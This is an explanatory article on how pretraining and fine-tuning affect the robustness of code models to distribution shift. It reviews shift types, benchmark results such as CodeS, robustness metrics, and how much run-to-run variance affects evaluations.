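# How pretraining and fine-tuning affect the robustness of code models to distribution shift

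## Code models, how they are trained and what changes around them

A code language model is a neural network that learns patterns from a large body of programs and uses them to complete, write, search, summarise or check other programs. These other programs usually differ somewhat from the ones it learned from, because they belong to other projects, call newer libraries or follow other conventions. Researchers call a difference between a model's training data and the data it is given in use or in a test *distribution shift*, and they call a model robust if it still performs well under the shift. Robustness depends on two stages of training. Pretraining comes first and takes most of the data and computing time. In this stage, the model learns from broad text and code that nobody has labelled for a task. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set chosen for a particular task, project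 or style.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Early code models are tiny by present standards. *CodeBERT* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2020) describes a model of the same name with 125 million parameters, or weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. The model is an encoder, meaning that it takes in a whole piece of code at once and turns each token (a keyword, a name, a bracket, or a fragment of one) into a list of numbers that a further layer can classify or compare. It does not write programs by itself.

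Feng and colleagues trained CodeBERT on 2.1 million functions paired with their documentation and 6.4 million functions without documentation, in six programming languages, all from public GitHub repositories. The training combined two tasks. In one, they hid 15% of the tokens and the model learned to restore them. In the other, simpler models swapped in plausible substitutes, and CodeBERT learned to identify which tokens were original. Neither task needs human labels, so pretraining can use millions of functions.

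Most models that now write code are decoders, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next token from the ones before it. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), encoders have an edge in classification, but decoders account for most of the recent successes. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) divides the field into general models such as GPT, Claude and LLaMA, which learn from natural language as well as code, and specialised ones such as StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder, which focus on code. Success rates on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, rose from single digits to over 95%. Developers now also give whole tasks to such models from the command line.

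Pretraining takes a model from initial weights θ₀ to weights θ̂, and fine-tuning takes it from θ̂ to θ*, in the notation of *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review whose vocabulary carries over well to code. Both stages work in much the same way, by running examples through the network, measuring the error and adjusting the weights to reduce it. They differ in their starting weights and their data. The initial weights θ₀ need not be random. Feng and colleagues started CodeBERT from the weights of RoBERTa, a model of ordinary text, and it did better at code search than a version that started from random weights.

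Fine-tuning can greatly change what a model is good for. In *Towards Efficient Fine-tuning of Pre-trained Code Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023) cite CodeBERT's results on code search, where the model must find the function that matches a description. CodeBERT scored 0.001 after pretraining alone and 0.694 after fine-tuning, on a scale where 1 means the right function always comes first.

Shi and colleagues compared the outputs of each layer before and after fine-tuning on five tasks, and found substantial changes only in the top two of twelve layers. The lower and middle layers, which mostly encode token types and syntax, stayed close to their pretrained state. The study did not measure how far the weights themselves moved. Freezing the embedding layer and up to five layers above it generally improved results by 1% to 4%, while freezing ten or eleven layers made them much worse. Fine-tuning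 these small models therefore seems to change mostly what the top layers produce, but the models may still lose old abilities because every answer passes through those layers.

The term "fine-tuning" covers more for current general models than it did for CodeBERT. The 2025 survey describes supervised training on instructions followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes programs and training adjusts its weights based on a reward, such as one for passing tests. Most of the controlled evidence on distribution shift concerns the older, supervised kind of fine-tuning.

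### What distribution shift means

Write x for an input and y for the correct answer. The training data then follow some joint distribution p(x, y), which factors into p(x), how often each input occurs, and p(y|x), how likely each answer is given the input:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x)

Distribution shift occurs when the joint distribution of inputs and labels differs between training and test data. It can differ in several ways, and a bug detector that labels functions "buggy" or "sound" illustrates two of them.

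Suppose a team trains the detector on web server code and runs it on device driver code. The functions look different, so p(x) changes, but a read past the end of an array is a bug in both places, so p(y|x) stays the same. This is usually called *covariate shift*.

Now suppose the training set is deliberately balanced, so half its functions are buggy, while only 1% are buggy in the company's own repository. Buggy and sound functions each look the same as before, and only the label frequencies p(y) have changed. If the detector flags 90% of buggy functions and 10% of sound ones in both settings, 90% of its alarms are correct on the balanced set, but only about one in twelve is correct in the repository.

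The correct answer can change even when the input stays the same. A model that predicts what a line of Python prints should answer 2 for `print(5 / 2)` under Python 2 and 2.5 under Python 3. Most authors call this change in p(y|x) *concept shift*. However well the model reads the line, it can't determine which answer is correct unless something else in the input indicates the version.

Papers use the names for types of shift inconsistently. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses "label shift" for a change in p(y), which *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls "prior probability shift". The 2022 review of generalisation research uses "label shift" for a change in p(y|x). It is therefore safer to compare papers by their formulas than by the terms they use.

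That review also suggests a practical way to handle concept shift by adding the missing context to the input. If the prompt states the Python version, `print(5 / 2)` under Python 3 and the same line under Python 2 become different inputs, so their different outputs no longer contradict each other. Whether the model then answers correctly depends on how much code labeled with its Python version it has trained on.

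In models that generate code, p(x) and p(y|x) are harder to separate. The model predicts the next token, which then becomes part of the input for the following prediction, so a change in how people write programs alters both.

### The shifts that code meets in practice

A code model can face distribution shift when it moves from one project, organisation or programmer to another, or from older code to newer. Libraries add, rename and remove functions between versions, and languages change too, as Python did. The format of the task can also change while the language stays the same. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) deliberately creates this last kind of shift. It uses algorithmic contest problems to fit predictors of whether generated code is correct, then evaluates them on practical tasks that call libraries, and vice versa.

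How much a given boundary matters varies a lot. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *CodeS*, built test sets for several kinds of shift from three collections of programs, where the task is to recognise which problem a program solves. For each collection they compared accuracy on held-out programs from the same source as the training set with accuracy on shifted ones. These are the results, in per cent, for a small convolutional network with no pretraining:

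| What differs from the training set | Python75 | Java250-S | Python800-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 96.9 → 97.0 | 84.2 → 84.4 | 77.9 → 78.4 |
| Programmer | 96.5 → 96.5 | 85.9 → 82.8 | 77.2 → 66.9 |
| Date of submission | 97.5 → 92.6 | no dates | no dates |
| Token frequencies | 97.5 → 61.0 | 89.0 → 65.9 | 79.3 → 53.8 |
| Shape of the syntax tree | 97.0 → 71.2 | 86.7 → 75.9 | 77.9 → 77.8 |

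Hu and colleagues conclude that shifts in tokens and syntax trees harm performance more than a change of programmer or date. The table supports this conclusion for tokens. It also supports it for syntax trees on two collections, but not on Python800-S, where unusual trees barely lowered the network's score and a change of programmer lowered it by ten points. The token and tree shifts are also extreme, because Hu and colleagues chose the programs that differed most from the rest.

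The small effect of date also deserves some caution. *Estimating Predictive Uncertainty Under Program Data Distribution Shift* (2021) likewise reports little effect from a change of version. But Hu and colleagues compared earlier and later solutions to the same contest problems, which is very different from asking a model to use a library that has since been redesigned.

Project and organisation boundaries look more serious, at least for some tasks. In *Exploring Distributional Shifts in Large Language Models for Code Analysis*, Arakelyan, Mao and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CodeT5, a model with 700 million parameters, on 32 JavaScript functions, either from the project under test or from a random other one. For summarising functions in English, the score for overlap with the real documentation was 16.8 with examples from the right project and 5.8 with examples from elsewhere. For writing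 functions from descriptions, the gap was much smaller, 18.6 against 14.7 on a related measure. Arakelyan and colleagues suspect that CodeT5 was too weak at writing code for the shift to show. Another possible reason is that projects document their code differently, so the "correct" summary of the same function changes from one project to the next, which would make this partly a concept shift.

Dart, a programming language developed at Google, provides a small example of how a change in coding convention can affect a model. Aye (2020), in *Sequence Model Design for Code Completion in the Modern IDE*, trained models to rank completion suggestions in a code editor. Dart's official style guide had changed to recommend leaving out the optional keyword `new` before constructor calls. Some time after the change, the models still suggested `new` because most of their training examples followed the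 old style.

Aye's system also ran static analysis, which uses the language's rules to work out what may legally come next. This guards well against invalid suggestions, but it could not filter out `new`, because code containing the keyword was still valid. The known case was easy to fix by stripping the keyword from the training files and training again, but Aye points out that nobody can do this for conventions that have yet to change. The models were recurrent networks, an older design, trained from scratch without a separate fine-tuning stage, so the case illustrates the influence of old training data in general. It also shows that adding recent code may not be enough if old code still outnumbers it.

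### Out-of-distribution for which training set?

For a network trained only once, "out-of-distribution" means "unlike the training set". A model that is pretrained and then fine-tuned has two training sets, so the term is ambiguous unless the relevant set is specified.

A team might fine-tune a bug detector on ten open-source projects and test it on an eleventh to see whether it carries over to a new project. No function from the eleventh project appears in the fine-tuning data. But if the underlying model was pretrained on a large crawl of GitHub that included that project, the test is out-of-distribution for fine-tuning and in-distribution for pretraining.

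If the detector does well on the eleventh project, fine-tuning may have taught it something about bugs that holds across projects. Or it may do well because the model had already learned that project's names, helper functions and idioms in pretraining. The pretraining data carried no "buggy" labels, but it may have included a later version of the same file with the bug fixed, which is nearly as useful as a label. The detector would lose that advantage on a twelfth project that a company has never published, and the team cannot estimate the loss from its score on the eleventh.

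The 2022 review classifies shifts by where they occur in the training pipeline, separating test data that differs from the fine-tuning set from test data that differs from the pretraining data. Most of the 619 natural-language experiments in the review tested only the shift between a model's final training set and its test set. In a growing share, researchers claimed to test generalisation without examining how the test data related to the training data. The review calls these *assumed* shifts and finds them mostly where researchers evaluate a pretrained model directly.

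Code research has the same problem. Besides CodeT5, Arakelyan and colleagues tested Codex, an OpenAI model whose training data is undisclosed, and acknowledged that this data may have included the dataset they used. They still saw a difference between familiar and unfamiliar projects. With eight examples from the right project in the prompt, Codex scored 19.0 on summarisation, against 6.8 with random examples. This is good evidence that examples from the right project help, but it doesn't show whether Codex had already trained on the test functions. That kind of contamination needs separate tests.

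### Why controlled studies use small models

Researchers can be sure what data a model was trained on if they pretrain it themselves. Weyssow, Zhou and colleagues (2023) did this in *On the Usage of Continual Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* to study how models perform on library interfaces that are new to them. They ruled out CodeBERT and CodeT5 because the pretraining data for either model might have included those interfaces. Instead, they started with 10 million Java methods, set aside those that used the chosen interfaces, and pretrained two models on more than 9 million of the rest.

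The controlled experiment was limited to small models, with 110 million and 125 million parameters, which took about seven days and two days respectively to pretrain on four graphics processors. The researchers explicitly excluded large language models because of the cost of pretraining them. Arakelyan and colleagues put Codex at over 100 billion parameters, roughly a thousand times as many. An experiment that compares several amounts or ages of pretraining data also needs a separate pretraining run for each version.

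Open models with published training data partly solve this problem. StarCoder's training set, for instance, is public, so a researcher can check whether it includes a particular project. But to see how removing that project changes the model, the researcher would have to train it again.

Small controlled models can show that a cause has an effect, for example that removing an interface from pretraining lowers accuracy on code that uses it. They are a poor guide to the size of that effect in a model trained on vastly more code, then on instructions, then by reinforcement learning. The effect could be smaller in the larger model because its training data includes so many similar interfaces, and fine-tuning methods could rank differently than they do on a 12-layer network. Tests on large commercial models measure the systems that people use, but when a score falls on newer or private code, outsiders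 can seldom tell whether the model failed to generalise or whether the earlier, higher score came from answers in its training data.

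## How robustness is measured

Researchers measure a code model's robustness by comparing its score on test data from the same source as a specified training set with its score on shifted data. There are several ways to combine the two scores, and they can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

### Four measures

Let a be a model's ordinary score and s its score on shifted data.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
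|---|---|---|
| Shifted score | s | How well does the model do on the new data? |
| Absolute drop | a − s | How many points does it lose? |
| Retention | s / a | What share of its ordinary score does it keep? |
| Effective robustness | s − β(a) | Does it do better on the new data than its ordinary score would predict? |

Some papers report relative degradation, (a − s) / a, which equals 1 minus retention. For example, *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) uses it to compare success rates on original and edited prompts.

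Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) introduced effective robustness in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* because models with better ordinary scores usually have better shifted scores too, so a higher shifted score may reflect general improvement. They tested 78 standard classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, on both the usual test set and ImageNet-V2, a later reproduction of that test set. Every classifier did worse on ImageNet-V2, but ordinary accuracy predicted shifted accuracy almost perfectly. The function β is the line fitted to such baseline models, and effective robustness is how far a model's shifted accuracy lies above that line.

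Here is an invented example. Suppose that the baseline line is β(a) = 0.8a − 5, in percentage points.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score | 90 | 60 |
| Shifted score | 72 | 46 |
| Absolute drop | 18 | 14 |
| Retention | 80% | 77% |
| Shifted score predicted by the line | 67 | 43 |
| Effective robustness | +5 | +3 |

Model B has the smaller drop, but model A is ahead on every other measure. On this line, a typical model loses 23 points if its ordinary score is 90 and 17 if it is 60, so weaker models have smaller drops without being any more robust. Retention has a milder bias, toward stronger models. The typical model keeps 74% of its score at 90 and 72% at 60, because the fixed loss of 5 points is a larger share of a low score. Its retention would be the same at every score only if the line passed through zero.

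Effective robustness also helps when the shifted test is harder. Problems that use a newer library might be more difficult even for a programmer who knows both versions, and then some of the drop has nothing to do with training data. Extra difficulty that affects all models alike lowers the whole line, so it largely cancels out of effective robustness. Taori and colleagues reduced the risk of a change in difficulty by using test sets whose labels people had checked, and they cite evidence that people do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2.

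Researchers usually fit the line after rescaling both accuracies with the logit function, ln(x / (1 − x)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. This keeps predicted accuracies between 0% and 100%. Without this rescaling, the straight line in the invented example would predict a negative score for any model below 6.25%.

A model can have high effective robustness and still be less accurate on shifted data than a model trained normally. Taori and colleagues tested classifiers trained on images altered to mislead them, using a video test that counts a classifier's worst result among several neighbouring frames. The classifiers' effective robustness averaged 6.7 points. But among ResNet-50 models, a common design, this training lowered accuracy on the shifted test by an average of 8.5 points. They therefore recommend also reporting how much a method changes shifted accuracy, which they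 call "relative robustness". This term is easy to confuse with relative degradation.

### Choosing the baseline models

An effective robustness of zero means that a model is typical of the baseline models, so the measure depends on the choice of baseline. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) fitted the line to 78 image classifiers trained from scratch, then measured 55 pretrained and fine-tuned ones against it, so effective robustness in their study estimates what pretraining adds. No pretrained model had an effective robustness above 1.80 points on ImageNet-V2, but some had far higher values on a test set of sketches.

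Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) applied the method to language in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. They evaluated more than 350 models and used fully fine-tuned ones as the baseline, so a positive value means that a model adapted in another way does better under distribution shift than a fully fine-tuned model with the same ordinary score. An effective robustness of +3 in their study therefore doesn't mean the same thing as +3 in the study by Cohen-Wang and colleagues. Model size had little effect on effective robustness in their evaluation.

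Their results also show that effective robustness can be a poor guide to choosing a model. The best fully fine-tuned model scored over 10 points higher on the ordinary test than the best model given examples only in its prompt, yet the two did about equally well on the shifted tests. The prompted model has the higher effective robustness, but someone who only cares about the shifted data has no reason to prefer it.

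Fitting a line requires many models, which is a practical obstacle in code research. In some experiments, Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead tested one model at different stages of its training and fitted the line to those results. The same method could work for a small code model, provided the results lie on a line.

### Weak models and uneven ones

A model that solves few problems can show only a small absolute drop in score. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows this floor effect. It tested early code models on HumanEval prompts whose English descriptions had been edited without changing their intended meaning. There were ten kinds of edit, such as typos and paraphrases, with five versions of each, and a problem counted as solved only if the model solved every version. The drop and retention below are calculated from the paper's scores.

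| | GPT-J | CodeGen-16B-mono |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with original prompts | 12.2% | 30.5% |
| Solved under every edit | 3.7% | 12.8% |
| Absolute drop | 8.5 points | 17.7 points |
| Retention | 30% | 42% |
| Problems whose outcome changed | 11.0% | 35.4% |

GPT-J had the fewest changed outcomes of the nine models tested, and its drop is half that of CodeGen, but it lost a larger share of the problems it could solve. The last row also counts changes in both directions, and about half of CodeGen's were problems it first failed and then solved under at least one edit. Those changes show inconsistent behaviour, but not a loss of ability. Wang and colleagues advise reporting the score under edits, the relative drop and the share of changed outcomes together.

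Arakelyan and colleagues suspected such a floor effect when CodeT5 wrote functions. Retention does not remove the problem. In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) call it uninformative for weak models, because one model in their test of library knowledge kept 87.8% of its score but still ranked twelfth of thirteen. Retention is also unstable when scores are very low. A model that solves 4 of 100 ordinary problems and 3 of 100 shifted ones has a retention of 75%, and solving one more shifted problem would raise it to 100%.

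On some tasks, guessing scores well above zero. It is right half the time, for example, when half the functions in a bug-detection test set are buggy. A detector whose accuracy falls from 52% to 50% under distribution shift retains 96% of its accuracy but no longer does better than guessing. For such tasks, it makes more sense to subtract the accuracy of guessing from both scores before dividing the shifted score by the original.

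It is also hard to fit a reliable line when all the models being compared score above 95% on the ordinary test, as current models can on HumanEval, because their ordinary scores hardly differ.

All four measures can also miss failures on single versions of a library. Imagine one model that scores 80% on each of five versions, and another that scores 95, 90, 85, 80 and 50. Both average 80%, so if their ordinary scores are equal, the four measures are identical. A team whose software depends on the fifth version would see a large difference. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, a benchmark of data that changes over the years, handle this by reporting two numbers, where Rₜ is the score for period t:

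Average = mean of Rₜ over the test periods; Worst = lowest Rₜ

The same pair of measures works for library versions. Cipollone and colleagues instead take a composite score and subtract a penalty for variation between versions, which puts GPT-5.4 slightly ahead of GPT-5.5.

The worst score can be misleading, because scores on small groups of problems vary a lot by chance. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web development tasks, includes two runs of the same model at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most likely token. The first attempts in both runs should therefore have been identical. But 113 of 980 tasks switched between pass and fail, and 27 of 50 projects changed score, one of them from 30% to 0%. If the two scores had come from different library versions, a reader could easily have mistaken the drop for a serious failure to generalise.

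### Models with different pretraining data

Effective robustness is a valid way to compare models only if the standard test set is equally in-distribution for all of them, which is not the case when the models were trained on different data.

*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models generally appeared more robust when ImageNet was the ordinary test, but the ImageNet models mostly appeared more robust when the ordinary test came from YFCC.

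The reversal follows from the formula. A YFCC model does relatively badly on ImageNet because its training images came from elsewhere. Its low ordinary score lowers the prediction β(a), which makes its shifted score look good by comparison. The same happens to code models if the ordinary test consists of contest problems and one model was pretrained on contest solutions and the other on GitHub projects. The GitHub model's lower contest score gives it an advantage in effective robustness on any third kind of code.

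Shi, Carlini and colleagues propose using one ordinary test for each training source. With accuracies x and y on two such tests, they fit a plane instead of a line:

logit(predicted shifted accuracy) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

Effective robustness is again the actual accuracy on the shifted data minus the predicted accuracy. Measured this way, the average advantage of the YFCC models shrank from 2.59 points to 0.77. For models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images, it fell from 5.96 points to roughly zero.

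A plane fits any set of points at least as well as a line, so some of this shrinkage was bound to happen. A check on downloaded models that were not used in the fit is more convincing. Those pretrained on LAION averaged 22.59 points above the line but only 1.30 above the plane, so most of their apparent robustness came from the choice of ordinary test.

The method is hard to use for code. It requires knowing what every model was trained on, which rules out commercial models with undisclosed training data. It also requires many models. Shi, Carlini and colleagues used over 100 for each pair of training sources, whereas Weyssow and colleagues pretrained two. The plane also does not help if one model was pretrained on the supposedly shifted data.

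A simpler option is to compare versions of the same base model, for example before and after fine-tuning. Both versions share their pretraining data, and the change in their score on shifted data can be measured without a baseline line. The result applies only to that base model, but the cause of the change is much clearer.

### What counts as a correct answer

These measures all depend on how the test scores an answer. *Exact match* is the share of answers identical to a reference answer. *F1* gives partial credit by combining precision, the share of the model's items that are right, with recall, the share of the right items that it found:

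F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

LibEvoBench uses exact match for function names, and recall or F1 for parameters. If a function takes four parameters and a model lists five, three of them correctly, precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4, and F1 is about 0.67.

*Pass@1* is the chance that a model's first program passes the tests for a problem. It allows for different correct solutions, while exact match may count a harmless change of style as an error. Matching can also give credit for plausible code that does not run. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks of library change for relying on completion accuracy or function-name matching. Its own benchmark runs programs for each task in two environments, one with older library versions and one with newer ones.

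Drops measured with different scores aren't comparable. Suppose errors are independent and a program works only if all ten of its library calls are right. If the model gets each call right 99% of the time, the program works about 90% of the time. If a shift lowers the rate per call to 95%, the program works about 60% of the time. Retention is then 96% when counted by calls and 66% when counted by programs, for the same model and shift.

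When researchers run each problem several times, they can also measure reliability. If c of m runs succeed on a problem, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, then:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Pass@k estimates how often at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, and pass^k estimates how often all k succeed, with both averaged over problems. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in steps. One agent had a pass@1 of 34.4% and a pass@5 of 52.9%, but a pass^5 of only 15.5%. After a shift, a model might still solve a problem within five attempts but succeed in fewer of them, and pass@5 alone would not show that.

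### When a difference counts

A single run is weak evidence of a small difference. Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve combinations of model, agent software and temperature ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Pass@1 differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst runs of the same combination. Runs still differed at temperature 0, because details such as rounding and the batching of requests vary. Temperature also affected the score, by 11 points for one agent, so a study should use the same temperature for the ordinary and shifted tests.

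*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation that detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 36, since halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed.

More runs do not make up for having few problems, however. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) split the variance of a score into two parts. With N problems and R runs of each,

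variance of the score = (B + W / R) / N

where B reflects how much the chance of success differs between problems, and W how much the results of one problem vary between runs. Extra runs shrink only the second part. Zhou and colleagues gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, five times each. On average, about 80% of problems passed every time or failed every time, so even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence intervals by at most 23%. Of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking, 12 were too close to separate with 95% confidence.

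This is compatible with the advice to run agents many times, because the two studies address different questions. Repeated runs measure how well a model does on these particular problems. Claims about robustness are usually about new projects or library versions in general, for which the number and variety of problems matter more. The 23% also comes from single-step tasks at a low temperature and could be higher for agents.

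Suppose each test in the invented example had 100 problems and each model answered them once. The 95% intervals would be roughly 18 ± 11 points for model A's drop and 14 ± 14 points for model B's, so the data would not support ranking the models by drop. If the models' errors were independent, separating the two drops would take nearly 1,900 problems per test.

Comparing two models takes fewer problems if both answer the same ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the difference between the models on each question, which removes much of the variation due to some questions being harder than others. It also gives formulas for clustered standard errors, which account for related questions. These are important for code because functions from one project tend to resemble each other. Two hundred functions from four projects may provide little more information about new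 projects than four independent observations would.

Zhou and colleagues also warn against treating five runs of 99 problems as 495 independent results. Doing so made the confidence intervals for conclusions about new problems about half as wide as they should have been. They recommend calculating the interval by resampling whole problems, and using two or three runs to find out how much of the variance comes from repetition. Measurements of effective robustness are also affected by error in the fitted line, and Taori and colleagues calculated a confidence region for that line too.

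### The minimum to report

A claim that one code model is more robust than another should come with at least the following:

- The ordinary and shifted scores of both models, from which readers can calculate drop and retention and spot a floor effect.
- The training set, pretraining or fine-tuning, from which the shifted data differs, and whatever is known about the other one.
- The scoring rule, the temperature, and the number of problems and runs.
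- A confidence interval for the difference between the models, calculated by problem, or by project if the claim is about new projects.
- The score for each version or project, with its number of problems, if the claim covers several.

Anyone reporting effective robustness should also name the baseline models and show how well the line fits them. If the models have different or undisclosed pretraining data, the raw scores are safer evidence than a single effective robustness figure.

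## The size of pretraining

One model can have "more pretraining" than another in four ways. It may have been pretrained when the other wasn't, or it may have more parameters, more training tokens, or more varied training data. Developers usually increase these last three together, so comparing an old, small model with a new, large one can't show which of the three caused the difference. For code, the best evidence is about whether a model was pretrained at all. Most of the evidence on parameters and tokens comes from models of ordinary text.

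### Models with and without pretraining

For CodeS, Hu and colleagues trained five models to recognise which of a fixed list of problems a program solves. Python75 contains 200,462 accepted solutions to 75 problems from the contest site AtCoder. Java250-S and Python800-S contain 75,000 and 240,000 programs from an existing dataset, Project CodeNet. From each collection the researchers built up to five shifted test sets:

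- **Task.** They divided the problems themselves at random. In Python75, for example, 65 problems went into training and 10 into the shifted test.
- **Programmer.** For each problem they picked programmers at random and reserved all their submissions for the shifted test.
- **Time.** They reserved the newest submissions to each problem. Only Python75 has dates.
- **Token.** They counted the tokens in all solutions to a problem and reserved files with tokens that the other solutions rarely or never use.
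- **Syntax tree.** They measured how far each file's syntax tree lies from those of the other solutions to the same problem, and reserved the files with the greatest average distance.

In each case they split the remaining files at random into a training set and an ordinary test set.

Under task shift, the small convolutional network scored exactly 0% on all three collections. The network can only predict problems from its training set, and the test programs solve other problems, so any model with the same outputs would score 0%, even one that analyzed code perfectly.

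Hu and colleagues also used the task split to test whether software can detect that a program is unfamiliar. The simplest detector flags a program when the model assigns a low probability even to its most likely answer. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, it scored 91.3 on Python75, 81.0 on Java250-S and 78.9 on Python800-S. Detectors designed for images and ordinary text mostly did much worse. A classifier may therefore be less confident when it can't give the right answer.

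The other four shifts keep the same problems in training and testing, so they do test generalisation. Two of the five models had no pretraining: the convolutional network, which takes tokens in order, and a simpler one that takes them as an unordered bag. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the three pretrained models, RoBERTa, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, on each training set. GraphCodeBERT also uses information about how values pass between variables. The table gives percentage accuracy on the ordinary test, then on the shifted test.

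| Model | Python75, tokens | Java250-S, tokens | Python800-S, tokens | Python75, trees | Java250-S, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 97.5 → 61.0 | 89.0 → 65.9 | 79.3 → 53.8 | 97.0 → 71.2 | 86.7 → 75.9 |
| Bag of tokens | 94.1 → 45.3 | 76.3 → 35.3 | 71.4 → 34.5 | 93.5 → 63.5 | 76.0 → 50.9 |
| RoBERTa | 98.3 → 95.0 | 96.6 → 87.4 | 97.0 → 88.5 | 99.5 → 86.7 | 96.8 → 87.5 |
| CodeBERT | 98.5 → 96.9 | 96.9 → 89.3 | 97.4 → 89.9 | 99.5 → 87.0 | 97.4 → 88.6 |
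| GraphCodeBERT | 98.5 → 96.4 | 97.3 → 89.9 | – | 99.5 → 87.2 | 97.8 → 89.3 |

(The missing entry is a probable misprint. The published figures for GraphCodeBERT repeat those for CodeBERT under a different shift.)

The pretrained models also held up better under the milder shifts. On Python800-S, the convolutional network dropped ten points on code from new programmers, but all three pretrained models improved slightly. On the newest Python75 submissions, the pretrained models gained about 1.4 points, while the small networks lost more than four.

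Python75 gives the fairest comparison because the convolutional network and RoBERTa have almost the same ordinary accuracy, 97.5% and 98.3%. That difference can hardly explain the 34-point gap between them under token shift. On Python800-S, RoBERTa's ordinary accuracy is 18 points higher, so part of its lead on the shifted test comes from being better at the task.

Even on Python75, RoBERTa differs from the small networks in more than pretraining. It is much larger and has a different architecture, and Hu and colleagues did not train that architecture from scratch for comparison. Tokenization may matter too. The researchers chose the unusual files with CodeNet's tokenizer, and both small networks come from CodeNet, so the token shift may affect their inputs more directly than those of the pretrained models.

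It is hard to guess how much the design contributes. In an earlier Java study, *Estimating Predictive Uncertainty Under Program Data Distribution Shift*, the simpler of two networks was more robust, but in CodeS the simplest network lost the most under token shift.

All three pretrained models also lost over 12 points on the unusual syntax trees of Python75. Hu and colleagues' later and larger benchmark, *CodeS++* (2026), includes shifts in program complexity, such as the number of nodes in the control-flow graph, which maps the possible orders of execution. Pretrained code models again lost significant accuracy. Fine-tuning methods meant to reduce the loss, such as Core-Set, which selects a small representative set of examples for further training, had only limited benefit.

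### Variety of data

Hu and colleagues suggest that the pretrained models are more robust because their pretraining covered diverse programming languages, and they point to CodeBERT's six. This explanation doesn't fit RoBERTa, which was pretrained on English text, although CodeS describes all three pretrained models as bimodal, meaning trained on both natural language and code. RoBERTa's data may have included some code from web pages, but nothing comparable to CodeBERT's collection in six programming languages.

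RoBERTa nevertheless did almost as well as CodeBERT. Under token shift, CodeBERT beat the convolutional network by 23 to 36 points, depending on the collection, and RoBERTa achieved between 92% and 96% of that gain. The variety of programming languages in CodeBERT's pretraining can therefore explain at most two points. Even that difference could have another cause, because CodeBERT started from RoBERTa's weights and so had more training in total, as well as its first real exposure to code.

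The fine-tuning sets in CodeS are large, with 45,000 to 144,000 programs for the shifts in the table, so RoBERTa had plenty of examples from which to learn programming syntax. CodeBERT's pretraining on code might help much more with only a few hundred fine-tuning examples.

Some evidence suggests that pretraining on extra languages improves ordinary accuracy. In *Comparing the Pretrained Models of Source Code by Re-pretraining*, Niu, Li and colleagues (2026) re-pretrained 14 earlier code models on one dataset of six languages. One of them, T5-learning, had originally used only the Java part of that dataset. After fine-tuning on a bug-fixing task, the original version produced exactly the right repair for about 10% of short functions and 3% of longer ones. The re-pretrained version did so for 16.6% and 7.3%, although the task used none of the added languages.

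However, the full dataset has about four times as many functions as its Java part, so the amount of data increased along with the variety. The two versions also come from separate studies, and Niu and colleagues did not test distribution shift. A cleaner test would pretrain several copies of one model on the same number of tokens and vary only the number of languages. Omissions from the pretraining data also matter, and the models that Weyssow and colleagues pretrained without certain library interfaces give more direct evidence of their effect.

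### Unfamiliar inputs and biased examples

If pretraining on English text can help a model handle unusual Python, the benefit must come from something more general than knowledge of many programming languages. Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining can help with inputs unlike any in the fine-tuning set, but not with misleading patterns in that set. They start from a model simple enough to solve exactly.

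Take a linear classifier with weights w, inputs x and labels y of +1 or −1. Fine-tuning uses gradient descent to minimise

L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−y · wᵀx))

where the sum runs over the fine-tuning examples. The gradient of this loss is a weighted sum of the inputs x, so every step moves w in a direction that those inputs span. Let W be the space they span. If W does not cover every possible direction, no step can change the part of w that lies at right angles to it. Given a suitable learning rate, and provided the loss has a minimum, fine-tuning ends at

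ŵ = w* + (the part of the starting weights at right angles to W)

where w* depends only on the fine-tuning data. For inputs within W, it makes no difference whether the starting weights came from pretraining or a random number generator. For inputs outside W, the starting weights can change the answer.

For example, suppose a bug detector has one feature that counts calls to a threading library and another that marks whether a file has a licence header. If no function in the fine-tuning set uses threads, the first weight keeps its pretrained value, which may well be useful for threaded code later. Now suppose that most buggy functions in the fine-tuning set come from files without a header. The fine-tuning data then determines the second weight, whatever its pretrained value was. When the company adds headers to all its files, the header feature misleads the pretrained detector as badly as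 it misleads one trained from scratch.

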